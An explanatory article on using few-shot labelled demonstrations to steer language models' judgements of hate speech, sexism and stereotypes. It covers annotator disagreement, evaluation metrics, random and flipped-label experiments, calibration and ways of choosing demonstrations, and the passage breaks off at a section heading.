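# Few-shot demonstrations as a way to steer language models' judgements about social groups, and where they fail

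## Labelled examples in a prompt as a way to set a classifier's standard

Few-shot prompting gives a language model a task by showing it a handful of solved cases. The user writes some example texts into the prompt, each followed by the right answer, and adds a new text at the end for the model to answer. People use the method for tasks such as translation and arithmetic, and also for social judgement, which means deciding whether a text about a social group is hateful, sexist, offensive or a stereotype. Content moderation needs many such judgements, and a prompt with labelled examples avoids the expense of training a new classifier to make them.

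A complete prompt of this kind can be very short:

```
Say whether each sentence states a stereotype about a
social group. Answer yes or no.

Sentence: Old people cannot learn to use new software.
Stereotype: yes

Sentence: Several pensioners on our street go swimming together.
Stereotype: no

Sentence: Women are naturally good with children.
Stereotype: yes

Sentence: Many Polish families moved to this town after 2004.
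Stereotype: no

Sentence: Germans are always punctual.
Stereotype:
```

The opening line is an instruction. Each of the four answered sentences is a demonstration, or shot, which consists of an example text and its label. A prompt with an instruction but no demonstrations is zero-shot, and one with a small number of demonstrations is few-shot. In-context learning means that a model adapts to a task using material in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The adaptation lasts only as long as the prompt does. In fine-tuning, developers change the weights by training the model further, usually on thousands of labelled texts.

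In this prompt, the user has labelled the sentence about women a stereotype even though it is a compliment of sorts. This user evidently counts flattering generalisations as stereotypes, so the answer for the sentence about Germans should be "yes". Another user might think a stereotype has to demean somebody, and would label the sentence about women "no" and want "no" for the sentence about Germans too. The two prompts would have the same instruction, but the one label that differs changes the standard the classifier should apply.

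How does the model get from the prompt to a verdict? For any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Suppose that after the last "Stereotype:" it gives 0.45 to "yes", 0.30 to "no", and spreads the remaining 0.25 over thousands of other tokens. The experimenter ignores the others and compares the label words. "Yes" wins, with 0.45 / 0.75 = 60% of the probability that the two labels share. For an instruction *I*, demonstrations made of texts *x*₁ … *x*ₖ and labels *c*₁ … *c*ₖ, and a new text *x*, the verdict is the label *c* with the highest value of

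P(*c* | *I*, *x*₁, *c*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *c*ₖ, *x*).

Demonstrations appear only among the conditions, to the right of the bar. They can change a verdict only by shifting these probabilities, and if "yes" remains the most probable answer, the user sees no change. A model's prior is the verdict it tends to give before it has seen any informative demonstrations. Steering means moving the model's verdicts from their zero-shot position towards the standard the user has in mind. If the model starts with a probability of 0.98 on "yes", the demonstrations must shift that probability a long way to change the verdict.

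Many experimenters skip the comparison of probabilities and read the answer the model writes. This is simpler, but the model may write something other than a label.

### Differing definitions and disagreeing annotators

Steering a classifier is useful mainly because people mean different things by "hateful". *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (Chiu, Collins and Alexander, 2021) cites a broad academic definition of hate speech as any intentional expression of prejudice against a social group. It also cites the Canadian Criminal Code, which covers public incitement and wilful promotion of hatred, and Twitter's policy at the time, which listed protected characteristics including caste and serious disease. Research datasets vary just as much. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a comparison of hate speech datasets, includes one definition limited to abuse of protected groups and another that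 also covers politics and sports.

The wording of the label also matters. *Learning from Disagreement* (Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) describes five English datasets with different standards. One defines sexism as implicit or explicit abuse of women on grounds of gender. Another reserves "hate speech" for language intended to attack a group's dignity by inciting violence or hatred. A third asks annotators whether anyone could find a post offensive. "Women are naturally good with children" would not count as hate speech under the second definition, because it incites neither violence nor hatred, but it might well be labelled offensive in the third dataset.

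People can share a definition and still apply it differently. A clear small example is HS-Brexit, a set of 1,120 tweets about immigration and Islam from the days around the 2016 referendum. In *Whose Opinions Matter?*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021) gave every tweet to the same six volunteers. Three were Muslim immigrants or students from developing countries (the target group), and three were researchers of western background with experience of annotating text (the control group). All six received the same guidelines and were briefed on them.

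Akhtar and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For hate speech, it was 0.35 across all six people, 0.43 within the control group and 0.58 within the target group. For pairs with one person from each group, it was only 0.20 to 0.28. The groups split three against three on 62 tweets, and the target group answered "hateful" every time. The closest case to the reverse was a tweet about deporting the British politician Anna Soubry, which two people in the control group and none in the target group marked as hateful. All six people agreed that a tweet was hateful in just 13 cases.

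Chance is unlikely to explain why all 62 went the same way, but the actual cause is harder to identify. The two groups differed in annotation experience as well as background, and with only three people in each, one or two unusually strict or lenient individuals could explain much of the difference. Whatever the cause, a model that closely matched one group on these tweets would fail to match the other.

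Other datasets show much more disagreement or much less. For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues had 43 crowd workers relabel 1,600 texts from two existing datasets on sexism and misogyny. The number of texts with a positive majority label rose from 346 to 503. Agreement among the workers was practically at chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.02. Careless work, a known problem in crowdsourcing, may explain some of that. But the labels also varied with the workers' attitudes. Those who scored high on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism were more likely to call a text sexist, and those who scored high on hostility to feminist demands were less likely to. By contrast, *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media* (2018) reports a kappa of 0.837 for three experts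 on prejudice and UK politics who labelled 4,000 tweets under common guidelines. So a small group with shared training can apply one standard consistently, though other people may not accept that standard.

A dataset can store this disagreement in more than one form. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), which describes a competition on learning from such data, includes a tweet from HS-Brexit that calls migration an invasion of soldiers. Six annotators judged whether the tweet was hateful, and they answered no, no, no, yes, yes, no. Each person's answer is an annotator-level label. The soft label records the proportions, here 67% not hateful and 33% hateful. The aggregated label is a single answer for the text, usually the majority's, which here is "not hateful".

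Most experiments score a model against aggregated labels, but a three-against-three split has no majority. Leonardelli and colleagues assigned the label at random in such cases, so chance decided which answer counted as correct for the 62 tweets on which the two groups were most sharply opposed. That is a large number in a dataset with only 106 tweets labelled hateful.

### Scoring a classifier when hateful texts are rare

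Those 106 tweets are under a tenth of the set, and such proportions are common. They make plain accuracy, the share of texts a model gets right, close to useless. Take an invented test of 1,000 texts, 100 of them hateful according to the labels:

| | Model answers "hateful" | Model answers "not hateful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is "hateful" | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Label is "not hateful" | 60 | 840 | 900 |

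The model is right 900 times, an accuracy of 90%. A program that answered "not hateful" to everything would also be right 900 times.

Precision and recall distinguish the two. Precision is the share of the model's "hateful" labels that are correct, here 60 out of 120, or 50%. Recall is the share of the hateful texts that the model labels correctly, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.55. The same calculation for the class "not hateful" gives 0.94. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.74, which gives the rare and common classes equal weight. The program that never labels a text "hateful" has an F1 of 0 for "hateful" and 0.95 for "not hateful", and a macro-F1 of 0.47.

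All of these scores depend on whose labels are treated as correct. A model that marked all 62 split tweets as hateful would be right on all of them under the target group's labels and wrong on all of them under the control group's.

### The first experiments

Few-shot prompting became prominent with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it on tasks such as translation, arithmetic and general knowledge, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations, about as many as the prompt could hold. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Overall, larger models gained more from demonstrations than smaller ones. For multiple-choice questions, the team compared the probabilities of the candidate answers, as in the example about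 punctual Germans. For two-way choices, they used meaningful words such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1.

Chiu and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could identify sexist and racist comments from YouTube and Reddit. With no demonstrations, its accuracy averaged 56%, where guessing would give 50%. With one demonstration, it averaged 55%. Three demonstrations for a single category (for example, two sexist comments and a harmless one) raised it to 67%. Accuracy was highest, at 83% for racism and 85% for sexism, when the prompt contained one sexist, one racist and one harmless comment and GPT-3 had to choose among three labels. The results also depended on which three comments were used, with F1 on racist text ranging from 69% to 87% across ten sets of demonstrations.

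A change in the mix of test comments does not explain the jump from 67% to the mid-eighties. The earlier test had equal numbers of harmless and hateful comments, but in the three-label test harmless comments outnumbered the hateful comments of each category two to one, so a program that always answered "neither" would have scored 67%. However, the published precision and recall imply that GPT-3 caught 94% of the racist comments and correctly passed about 78% of the harmless ones, which would give a score of 86% on an evenly balanced test.

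The scoring rule is a bigger worry. GPT-3 gave 143 different answers instead of three, including "hypocritical" and "vegan", and the rule counted answers like these as a correct "not racist" when the comment was harmless. When Chiu and colleagues required the answer to match the label, GPT-3 was right 65% of the time. Adding a one-line instruction that named the three permitted answers removed almost all other answers and raised accuracy to 71%, but it also cut recall on sexist comments from 79% to 50%.

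Prabhumoye, Kocielnik and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Instruction Prompts for Pretrained Language Models to Detect Social Biases*, used more demonstrations and larger models, up to the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG. Each prompt for a yes-or-no task held 32 labelled posts, 16 from each class, which a program picked for their similarity in wording to the post being classified. A question defining the category followed every post, and the model's answer was whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability. On offensive posts, MT-NLG reached an F1 of 82.2, against 78.8 for an earlier fine-tuned model. It was also slightly ahead on intentional insults and on insults aimed at groups. On lewd posts, which made up less than a tenth of the test, it scored 41.1 against 80.7, and on a second dataset of hateful, offensive and profane posts the fine-tuned system was well ahead.

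All of these results are for models from 2020 to 2022, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 would do with the same prompts.

### What a higher score can mean

When demonstrations raise a score, the model may have adopted the user's standard, but there are two more mundane explanations that a published score often cannot rule out.

Demonstrations may raise a model's score by correcting the format of its answers, because the model may already have had a suitable verdict but expressed it in a way the scoring could not use. Brown and colleagues found a format effect on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. A language model has no indication that it must stop after exactly one word unless demonstrations laid out as fill-in-the-blank exercises show it. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 86.4% with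 several, though a single demonstration lowered it to 72.5%. Format also affects the scoring of social judgements. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco found that Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, ignored the required answer format in up to 84% of zero-shot cases, and they counted every such failure as a "not hateful" or "not offensive" verdict. Demonstrations that only got the model to answer in the right format would have made its judgement appear much better.

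The other is elicitation, in which the demonstrations bring out a skill the model already had. The internet text used to train a model contains many insults and many objections to insults, so a few labelled posts may simply indicate which familiar task this is. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned anything new from its prompt or recognised a pattern from its training. The difference hardly matters to a user with an ordinary standard, because the verdicts improve either way, but it matters a great deal when the user's standard departs from the model's prior.

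Steering in the full sense requires changing the model's standard, so that it gives a different verdict on a text because this user's demonstrations call for it, including when its prior favours the opposite verdict. Some evidence comes from a test in which Prabhumoye and colleagues reversed every label in the prompt, so that insults were labelled "No" and harmless posts "Yes". They measured AUC, the probability, as a percentage, that the model ranks a randomly chosen insult above a randomly chosen harmless post, where 50 is chance. MT-NLG scored 76.6 with correct labels, 61.1 when half the labels were random, and 38.1 when all were reversed.

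Prabhumoye and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness to wrong labels, since the model still identified insults more than a third of the time. But a score below 50 means that the ranking had reversed, so the model was at least partly following the labels. Had it followed them completely, the score would have been about 23 (100 minus 76.6). MT-NLG therefore applied a standard that nobody holds, somewhere between its prior and its instructions.

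Reversed labels are artificial, and a more telling test would use two standards that real people hold. One could label the same demonstrations once as the HS-Brexit target group did and once as the control group did, then compare the model's verdicts on tweets where the groups disagree. If the demonstrations supplied only format or brought out an existing skill, both prompts should produce similar verdicts on those tweets. If they changed the standard, the verdicts should differ in the direction of each group's labels. The ability to use information in the prompt to override a prior in this way is now called in-context steerability. A rise in macro-F1 against majority labels is weak evidence of it, because the model's prior may already reflect the majority's view.

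## What a model takes from a demonstration: format, label frequencies and the link between text and label

The four demonstrations in the stereotype prompt show a model that the answer is a single word, "yes" or "no", that the texts are short sentences about social groups, and that half of the labels are "yes". Only the pairing of each label with its sentence shows whether this user counts flattering generalisations as stereotypes. A user who does not would change the label on the sentence about women to "no", which would also reduce the share of "yes" labels from a half to a quarter.

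Researchers have separated these signals by corrupting one at a time and measuring how far the model's score drops. The best-known experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models that are now old.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 datasets that included hate speech. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. They compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with random labels, in which an insult was as likely to be labelled "not hateful" as "hateful". Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification tasks, though they should have removed the benefit of the demonstrations if the models had learned the task from the pairing of text and label.

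Other changes did more damage:

| Change to the demonstrations | Compared with | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Correct labels | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random labels on unrelated sentences | Random labels on texts of the right kind | 3 to 16 points lower in most set-ups |
| Random English words as labels | Random labels from the right set | 5 to 16 points lower |
| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | No demonstrations | About the same, or worse |

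The figure for random English words applies when the model picks the most probable label for a text. Min and colleagues also had the model pick the label that makes the text most probable, and with that method the label words hardly mattered.

These results suggest that the demonstrations worked mainly by eliciting abilities the models already had. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning means capturing the link between text and label.

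That conclusion was too strong. The average drop was small, but some effects were larger, such as a drop of nearly 14 points on financial news for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Several of the smaller models hardly beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so their scores had little room to fall. The correct labels also mostly followed the ordinary meanings of the label words, so they gave the models little new information. But when a user's standard is unusual, only the pairing of text and label conveys it, unless the prompt also contains a written definition.

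### Recognising a familiar task and learning a new pairing

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two processes. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the texts and labels and then applies its prior. In task learning, it acquires the pairing that the demonstrations show. A model that relied on recognition alone would treat the texts and the labels as two separate piles. Leaving out the instruction, its probabilities would satisfy

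P(*c* | *x*₁, *c*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *c*ₖ, *x*) = P(*c* | {*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ}, {*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ}, *x*),

so shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would change nothing.

Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure recognition alone. To measure learning alone, they removed all wording that hinted at the task and used symbols such as 0 and 1 as labels, reassigned to the classes at random for each prompt. Correct labels in ordinary words allowed both processes. They tested all three versions on 16 datasets, five of them about toxic language, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

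On average, recognition stayed flat with larger models and more demonstrations, while learning improved with both. On a set of tweets about immigrants and women, the largest GPT-3 model with random labels was right 56% of the time with 8 demonstrations and 57% with 32. Over the same increase in demonstrations, its accuracy rose from 55% to 64% with arbitrary symbols and from 59% to 66% with correct labels. The smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose only from 51% to 52%. Each figure is based on only 150 tweets, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the averages over all the datasets show the same pattern.

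Even so, a model could learn that "1" stands for "hateful" just by matching the symbol to a concept it already has, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge may be an advanced form of recognition. Steering requires more, because the user wants to change which texts the model counts as hateful.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) had models predict who wrote each of a set of private messages between two of its authors. The models could not have recognised this task, because they could not have seen the messages in training and no ready-made concept separates the two writing styles. Every Llama-2 model, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, did better than chance, as did all but one of the other models. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model a new distinction, at least to some extent.

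Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label experiment but reached a different conclusion. Accuracy changes only when a verdict flips, so they measured the probability that each model gave to the correct label. On a hate speech dataset, the average log probability for Llama-2-70B was 0.34 higher with correct labels than with random ones, making the probability about 1.4 times as high. A fall of that size, such as from 0.90 to 0.64, would not change the verdict or the accuracy score. The harm from random labels also grew with the size of the model and the number of demonstrations. Min and colleagues had used 16 demonstrations in most of their tests, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters.

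Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, later traced the two processes to attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They used six open models of 3 to 34 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Yi families. Some heads pushed the model's internal state towards the label words as a group and away from the rest of the vocabulary. Others pushed it towards one label and away from the competing labels, and these heads drew more on the new text. The two sets of heads overlapped little, and the team could disrupt recognition and learning separately. The tasks were sentiment, question types and logical inference, so the study provides no direct evidence about hate speech, but any classifier has to settle on the permitted labels and then choose between them.

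### Labels that contradict the prior

Random labels contain no pattern, so a model loses nothing by ignoring them. Flipped labels, which Prabhumoye and colleagues also used, consistently pair text and label in a way that contradicts the ordinary meaning of the words. Experimenters usually score answers against the original labels, so on a two-way task, a model that follows the flipped demonstrations more often than not will score below 50%.

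Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on six datasets, including ETHOS, a collection of online comments with hate speech labels. Their prompts held 16 demonstrations per class. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with correct labels and 22.5% with all labels flipped. A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would have scored about 10%. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell to the level of guessing but not below it, and the accuracy of other small models barely changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale.

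They also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version that had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM never fell clearly below chance on flipped labels. Yet when the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM model beat its untuned counterpart by 9.6 points. So tuning helped the models learn a pairing with meaningless labels but made them less likely to learn one that contradicted the labels' usual meaning. Someone with an unusual standard for "hateful" might therefore get better results with neutral labels such as A and B. Kossen and colleagues offer some support, since their models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones, but neither team tested this with a standard that real people hold.

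Kossen and colleagues are more doubtful that large models override their priors. The Llama and Falcon models they tested followed flipped labels more often than chance, including on hate speech. However, the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap had stopped closing by the time the prompt was full. An instruction that explained the flip helped at first and then made no difference. These results are closer to those of Wei and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In Wei and colleagues' test, text-davinci-002 followed correct labels 90.3% of the time and flipped ones 77.5%, so its override was incomplete too.

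A single unusual label may have much less effect than a prompt full of consistently flipped labels. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, placed the test item itself among six demonstrations and gave it a wrong label. On tasks the models recognised, smaller models tended to copy the wrong label, while larger ones, up to 40 billion parameters, tended to keep to their prior. On tasks the models did not recognise, they copied the label of the most similar demonstration whether it was right or wrong. The team did not test social judgements, but if the pattern holds there, a large model might disregard the one unusual label in the stereotype prompt, which is the label that matters most to the user.

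Small models have become more responsive to labels since the first experiments. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across 16 datasets, including hate speech, scores varied substantially with the share of correct labels, contrary to Min and colleagues' findings. When none or only a quarter of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations lowered the scores. When the labels were consistently flipped, all seven models shifted towards the flipped labels, which Wei and colleagues had seen only in far larger models. But the paper reports gains relative to performance without demonstrations, so they do not show that any model followed the flipped labels most of the time.

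### A test with inverted labels on ETHOS

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that few-shot prompts cannot override the meaning of label words in models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. He tested eight open models of this size on eight datasets, including ETHOS, giving them up to eight demonstrations with either correct or inverted labels. The "semantic override rate" was zero for every model and dataset.

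The zero is uninformative because the rate counts verdicts that match both the true label and the inverted label, and no verdict can match both. If the true label is "hateful", for example, the inverted one is "not hateful". The rate would be zero whether a model followed every inverted label or ignored them all.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an accuracy of 66.4% on ETHOS zero-shot, 66.8% with eight correctly labelled demonstrations and 53.7% with eight whose labels were inverted. With correct labels, 84.7% of its verdicts matched its zero-shot verdicts, so its prior evidently had a strong influence. But the correctly labelled demonstrations had more effect than the small change in accuracy suggests. About 15% of the verdicts changed, and the published figures imply that corrections and new errors almost cancelled out. The demonstrations corrected about 23% of the wrong zero-shot verdicts (the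 rescue rate) and made about 11% of the right ones wrong (the corruption rate).

For all eight models, the gap between accuracy with correct labels and accuracy with inverted labels is a better guide to whether the pairing mattered. The demonstration texts were the same in both conditions, so a model that ignored the labels would have a gap of zero. These are the ETHOS results with eight demonstrations, in per cent:

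| Model | Zero-shot | Correct labels | Inverted labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 40.5 | 75.2 | 34.6 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.0 | 68.4 | 59.4 | 9.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 67.8 | 72.4 | 56.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.3 | 78.1 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruct | 30.2 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 37.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruct | 59.9 | 69.1 | 57.3 | 11.8 |
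| Gemma-3-12B, instruct | 62.8 | 75.1 | 43.1 | 32.0 |

Four models scored below 50% with inverted labels, so most of their verdicts agreed with the inverted demonstrations. Three of the four were already below 50% zero-shot, which makes their results weaker evidence of an override. Gemma-3-12B is the clearest case, since inverted labels took it from 62.8% to 43.1%. Instruction tuning can make a large difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 41 points in the base model and 13 in the tuned one, which fits what Wei and colleagues saw in PaLM. But Gemma-3-12B is also tuned, so tuning does not always make a model ignore inverted labels. These experiments do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

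### Frequent, recent and common labels

Demonstrations can also shift verdicts in ways that have nothing to do with what the texts say. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, identified three such biases in GPT-3:

- Majority label bias favours the label that occurs most often in the prompt. With a single demonstration, GPT-3 frequently just repeated its label, which may be why one demonstration brought Chiu and colleagues no improvement.
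- Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. With three positive film reviews followed by one negative review, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.
- Common token bias favours words that are frequent in the training text. In a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Recency bias helps explain why accuracy depends on the order of the demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues later found a related effect when they switched from ordinary to flipped labels, or the other way round, halfway through a prompt. Even when the prompt contained equal numbers of both, the models' predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last.

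Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed a simple correction called contextual calibration. The experimenter keeps the demonstrations but replaces the new text with an empty or meaningless input, such as "N/A". Since there is nothing to judge, any preference for one label should come from the prompt and the label words. The experimenter then divides each label's probability for the new text by its probability for the empty input and rescales the results to add up to 1.

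Suppose the empty input gets 0.70 for "hateful" and 0.30 for "not hateful", and a test sentence gets 0.65 and 0.35. The division gives

- hateful: 0.65 / 0.70 = 0.93
- not hateful: 0.35 / 0.30 = 1.17

After rescaling, "hateful" has a probability of 0.93 / (0.93 + 1.17) = 0.44, so the verdict changes to "not hateful". The prompt's bias towards "hateful" was the only reason for the original verdict, since the sentence scored slightly lower than an empty input. With two labels, the procedure is equivalent to raising the threshold for "hateful" from 0.50 to 0.70. It increased average accuracy on GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 points and made results less dependent on the prompt, but the tests covered sentiment, topics and facts, not social judgements.

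The method assumes that an empty input is neutral, which is not always true. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both are replaced with "N/A", the model favours "yes", apparently because the two texts are identical. In hate speech detection, an empty comment is not neutral either, because it really is not hateful. If a model gives it a probability of 0.10 for "hateful", that may be a reasonable estimate rather than a bias. Calibration would still lower the threshold to 0.10, so a harmless comment with a probability of 0.15 would be labelled hateful, with a calibrated probability of 0.61.

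More fundamentally, moving a threshold cannot change how a model ranks the texts. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, describe a two-way classifier with an accuracy of only 30% because it ranks texts largely the wrong way round. The best threshold raises its accuracy only to about 50%. They instead replace the log odds *m*, the logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's, with *wm* + *b*. Earlier methods in effect adjust only *b*, whereas a negative *w* reverses the ranking. To estimate *w* and *b* without extra data, they put some of the demonstrations in the prompt and use the rest as test items. On a five-way sentiment task with eight demonstrations, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 25% to 44%.

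The same distinction helps explain why MT-NLG's ranking of insults reversed in Prabhumoye and colleagues' experiment. A general tendency towards one label cannot reorder the texts, and the prompts stayed balanced whichever way the labels were assigned, so the pairing of texts with labels must have had an effect.

The effect of label frequencies would be harder to rule out in a test of steering with HS-Brexit. Prompts with the Muslim target group's labels would usually contain more "hateful" labels than prompts with the control group's, and majority label bias alone would make a model flag more tweets. On the 62 tweets that split the groups, the target group always answered "hateful", so this bias would look the same as adopting the target group's standard. One safeguard is a comparison prompt with the same texts and labels, but with the labels shuffled among the texts. Only a shift in the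 model's answers beyond what that prompt produces would be evidence that the model had picked up the group's standard.

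## How the choice and order of demonstrations change verdicts

A user with 500 labelled posts and room for 20 in the prompt must choose which 20 to include and in what order. Both choices can change the model's verdicts, even when every label is correct. Researchers have tested many rules for choosing and ordering demonstrations, and on social judgements the rules have mostly made small differences to average scores. But the model can still give different verdicts on many individual texts under two prompts that look equally reasonable.

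### Ways of choosing demonstrations

Suppose the sentence to judge is "Germans are always punctual", and the user has a pool of sentences already labelled as stereotypes or not. There are five common ways to pick from the pool:

- Random selection draws sentences by lot. If a tenth of the pool are stereotypes, a draw of eight has a 43% chance of containing none.
- Balanced selection fixes the number for each label first, say four and four, and then draws within each label. Both labels are certain to appear, but the rare one appears far more often than it does in real life.
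- Similarity selection uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a program computes for each sentence so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program takes the sentences closest to the one about Germans, perhaps "The Swiss are never late". An older method, BM25, scores shared words and gives rare words more weight.
- Varied selection sorts the embeddings into clusters and takes one sentence from each, so that the prompt might cover nationality, age, gender and occupation.
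- Selection by disagreement ranks the pool by how much the annotators disputed each label and takes the most disputed sentences. It requires several people's labels for every sentence.

Some methods are hybrids. Maximal marginal relevance builds the set one sentence at a time, adding the sentence *d* with the highest value of

λ · (similarity of *d* to the new text) − (1 − λ) · (similarity of *d* to the closest sentence already chosen).

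With λ = 0.5, a sentence with a similarity of 0.90 to the new text and 0.95 to a sentence already in the set scores 0.45 − 0.475 = −0.025. A sentence with similarities of 0.70 and 0.20 scores 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, so the program picks the second sentence.

Similarity selection retrieves a new set of demonstrations for each text to be judged, while the other methods can use one fixed set for all texts. A fixed set can take little work to prepare, since one person can write 20 examples and read them through to check that they express the intended standard. Retrieval needs a pool large enough to contain close matches for most new texts, and every label in the pool must follow that standard. With retrieval, the model may also judge two nearly identical posts after seeing different examples.

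### Retrieved examples compared with random ones

The most recent thorough comparison used German tweets. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, asked models whether each of 3,263 tweets was criminally relevant under Germany's laws on insult and defamation. This is a neighbour of hate speech detection, because the law protects individuals and specific groups. About 13% of the tweets were positive cases. Each few-shot prompt held eight demonstrations, half of them positive, in random order. The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over four versions of the instruction:

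| Demonstrations | Gemma-4 26B | Gemma-4 E4B | Qwen3.5 9B | EuroLLM 22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.658 | 0.532 | 0.551 | 0.240 |
| Random | 0.696 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 0.388 |
| Similar, by embedding | 0.709 | 0.607 | 0.579 | 0.438 |
| Similar, by shared words | 0.693 | 0.594 | 0.583 | 0.430 |
| Similar, both lists merged | 0.705 | 0.598 | 0.579 | 0.427 |
| Varied, by cluster | 0.701 | 0.606 | 0.596 | 0.384 |
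| Maximal marginal relevance | 0.709 | 0.584 | 0.576 | 0.401 |

Any demonstrations were better than none. Using embeddings to retrieve similar tweets as demonstrations then raised scores by about 0.01 for the two Gemma models and 0.05 for EuroLLM, but lowered Qwen3.5's by 0.016. The number of demonstrations seems to matter at least as much. In a preliminary test, going from 4 to 32 raised the four models' average score from 0.532 to 0.613, although Gemma-4 26B stopped improving at eight.

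Retrieval probably has a weak effect partly because similar texts often deserve different labels. "Many Polish families moved to this town after 2004" and "Polish families only moved to this town for the benefits" share a topic and most of their words, but only the second is a stereotype. An embedding that mostly reflects topic would place them close together.

The random demonstrations in this experiment were redrawn for every tweet, so a lucky or unlucky set could affect only one verdict. A user with one fixed set depends more on luck but can also search for a good set. Gnadt and colleagues drew 30 balanced sets of eight, tried each on the same 300 labelled tweets with Gemma-4 26B and kept the best. With that set, the model scored 0.754, against 0.733 for the best retrieval method under the same instruction. The 300 tweets came from the same labelled data as the final test, which may have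 raised the chosen set's score slightly, and the team ran the search for only one model.

Each of the four positive examples in the winning set insults a particular person. The negative examples include "Krankes Pack!" ("sick rabble"), which has no identifiable target. This difference matches a legal distinction, so the set may have worked by showing the model that distinction, but a search of this kind cannot establish why one set outperforms another.

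The same team also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.440 with a minimal zero-shot prompt and 0.716 with retrieved demonstrations and a step-by-step breakdown of the law. The second prompt added both at once, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

Results for toxic comments are similar. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B with up to 128 demonstrations. At its best number of demonstrations, Llama reached an F1 of 0.971 with either balanced random or balanced similar examples. For the other two models, random examples were ahead by 0.002 and 0.003. Llama did poorly, however, when the demonstrations were similar comments retrieved without balancing the labels. Similar comments often share a label, so such a prompt may contain mostly one label, and the model's bias towards the majority label would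 then skew its verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues also combined toxicity, spam and negative film reviews into a single "harmful" category. Similar examples worked better in short prompts, but random ones worked better as the prompt grew. Llama's best score was 0.918 with 192 random examples and 0.863 with similar ones. The researchers suggest that variety matters more than similarity once the prompt has room for many examples. That seems plausible for such a mixed category, but a user with one narrow standard may gain less from variety.

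### Examples that annotators dispute

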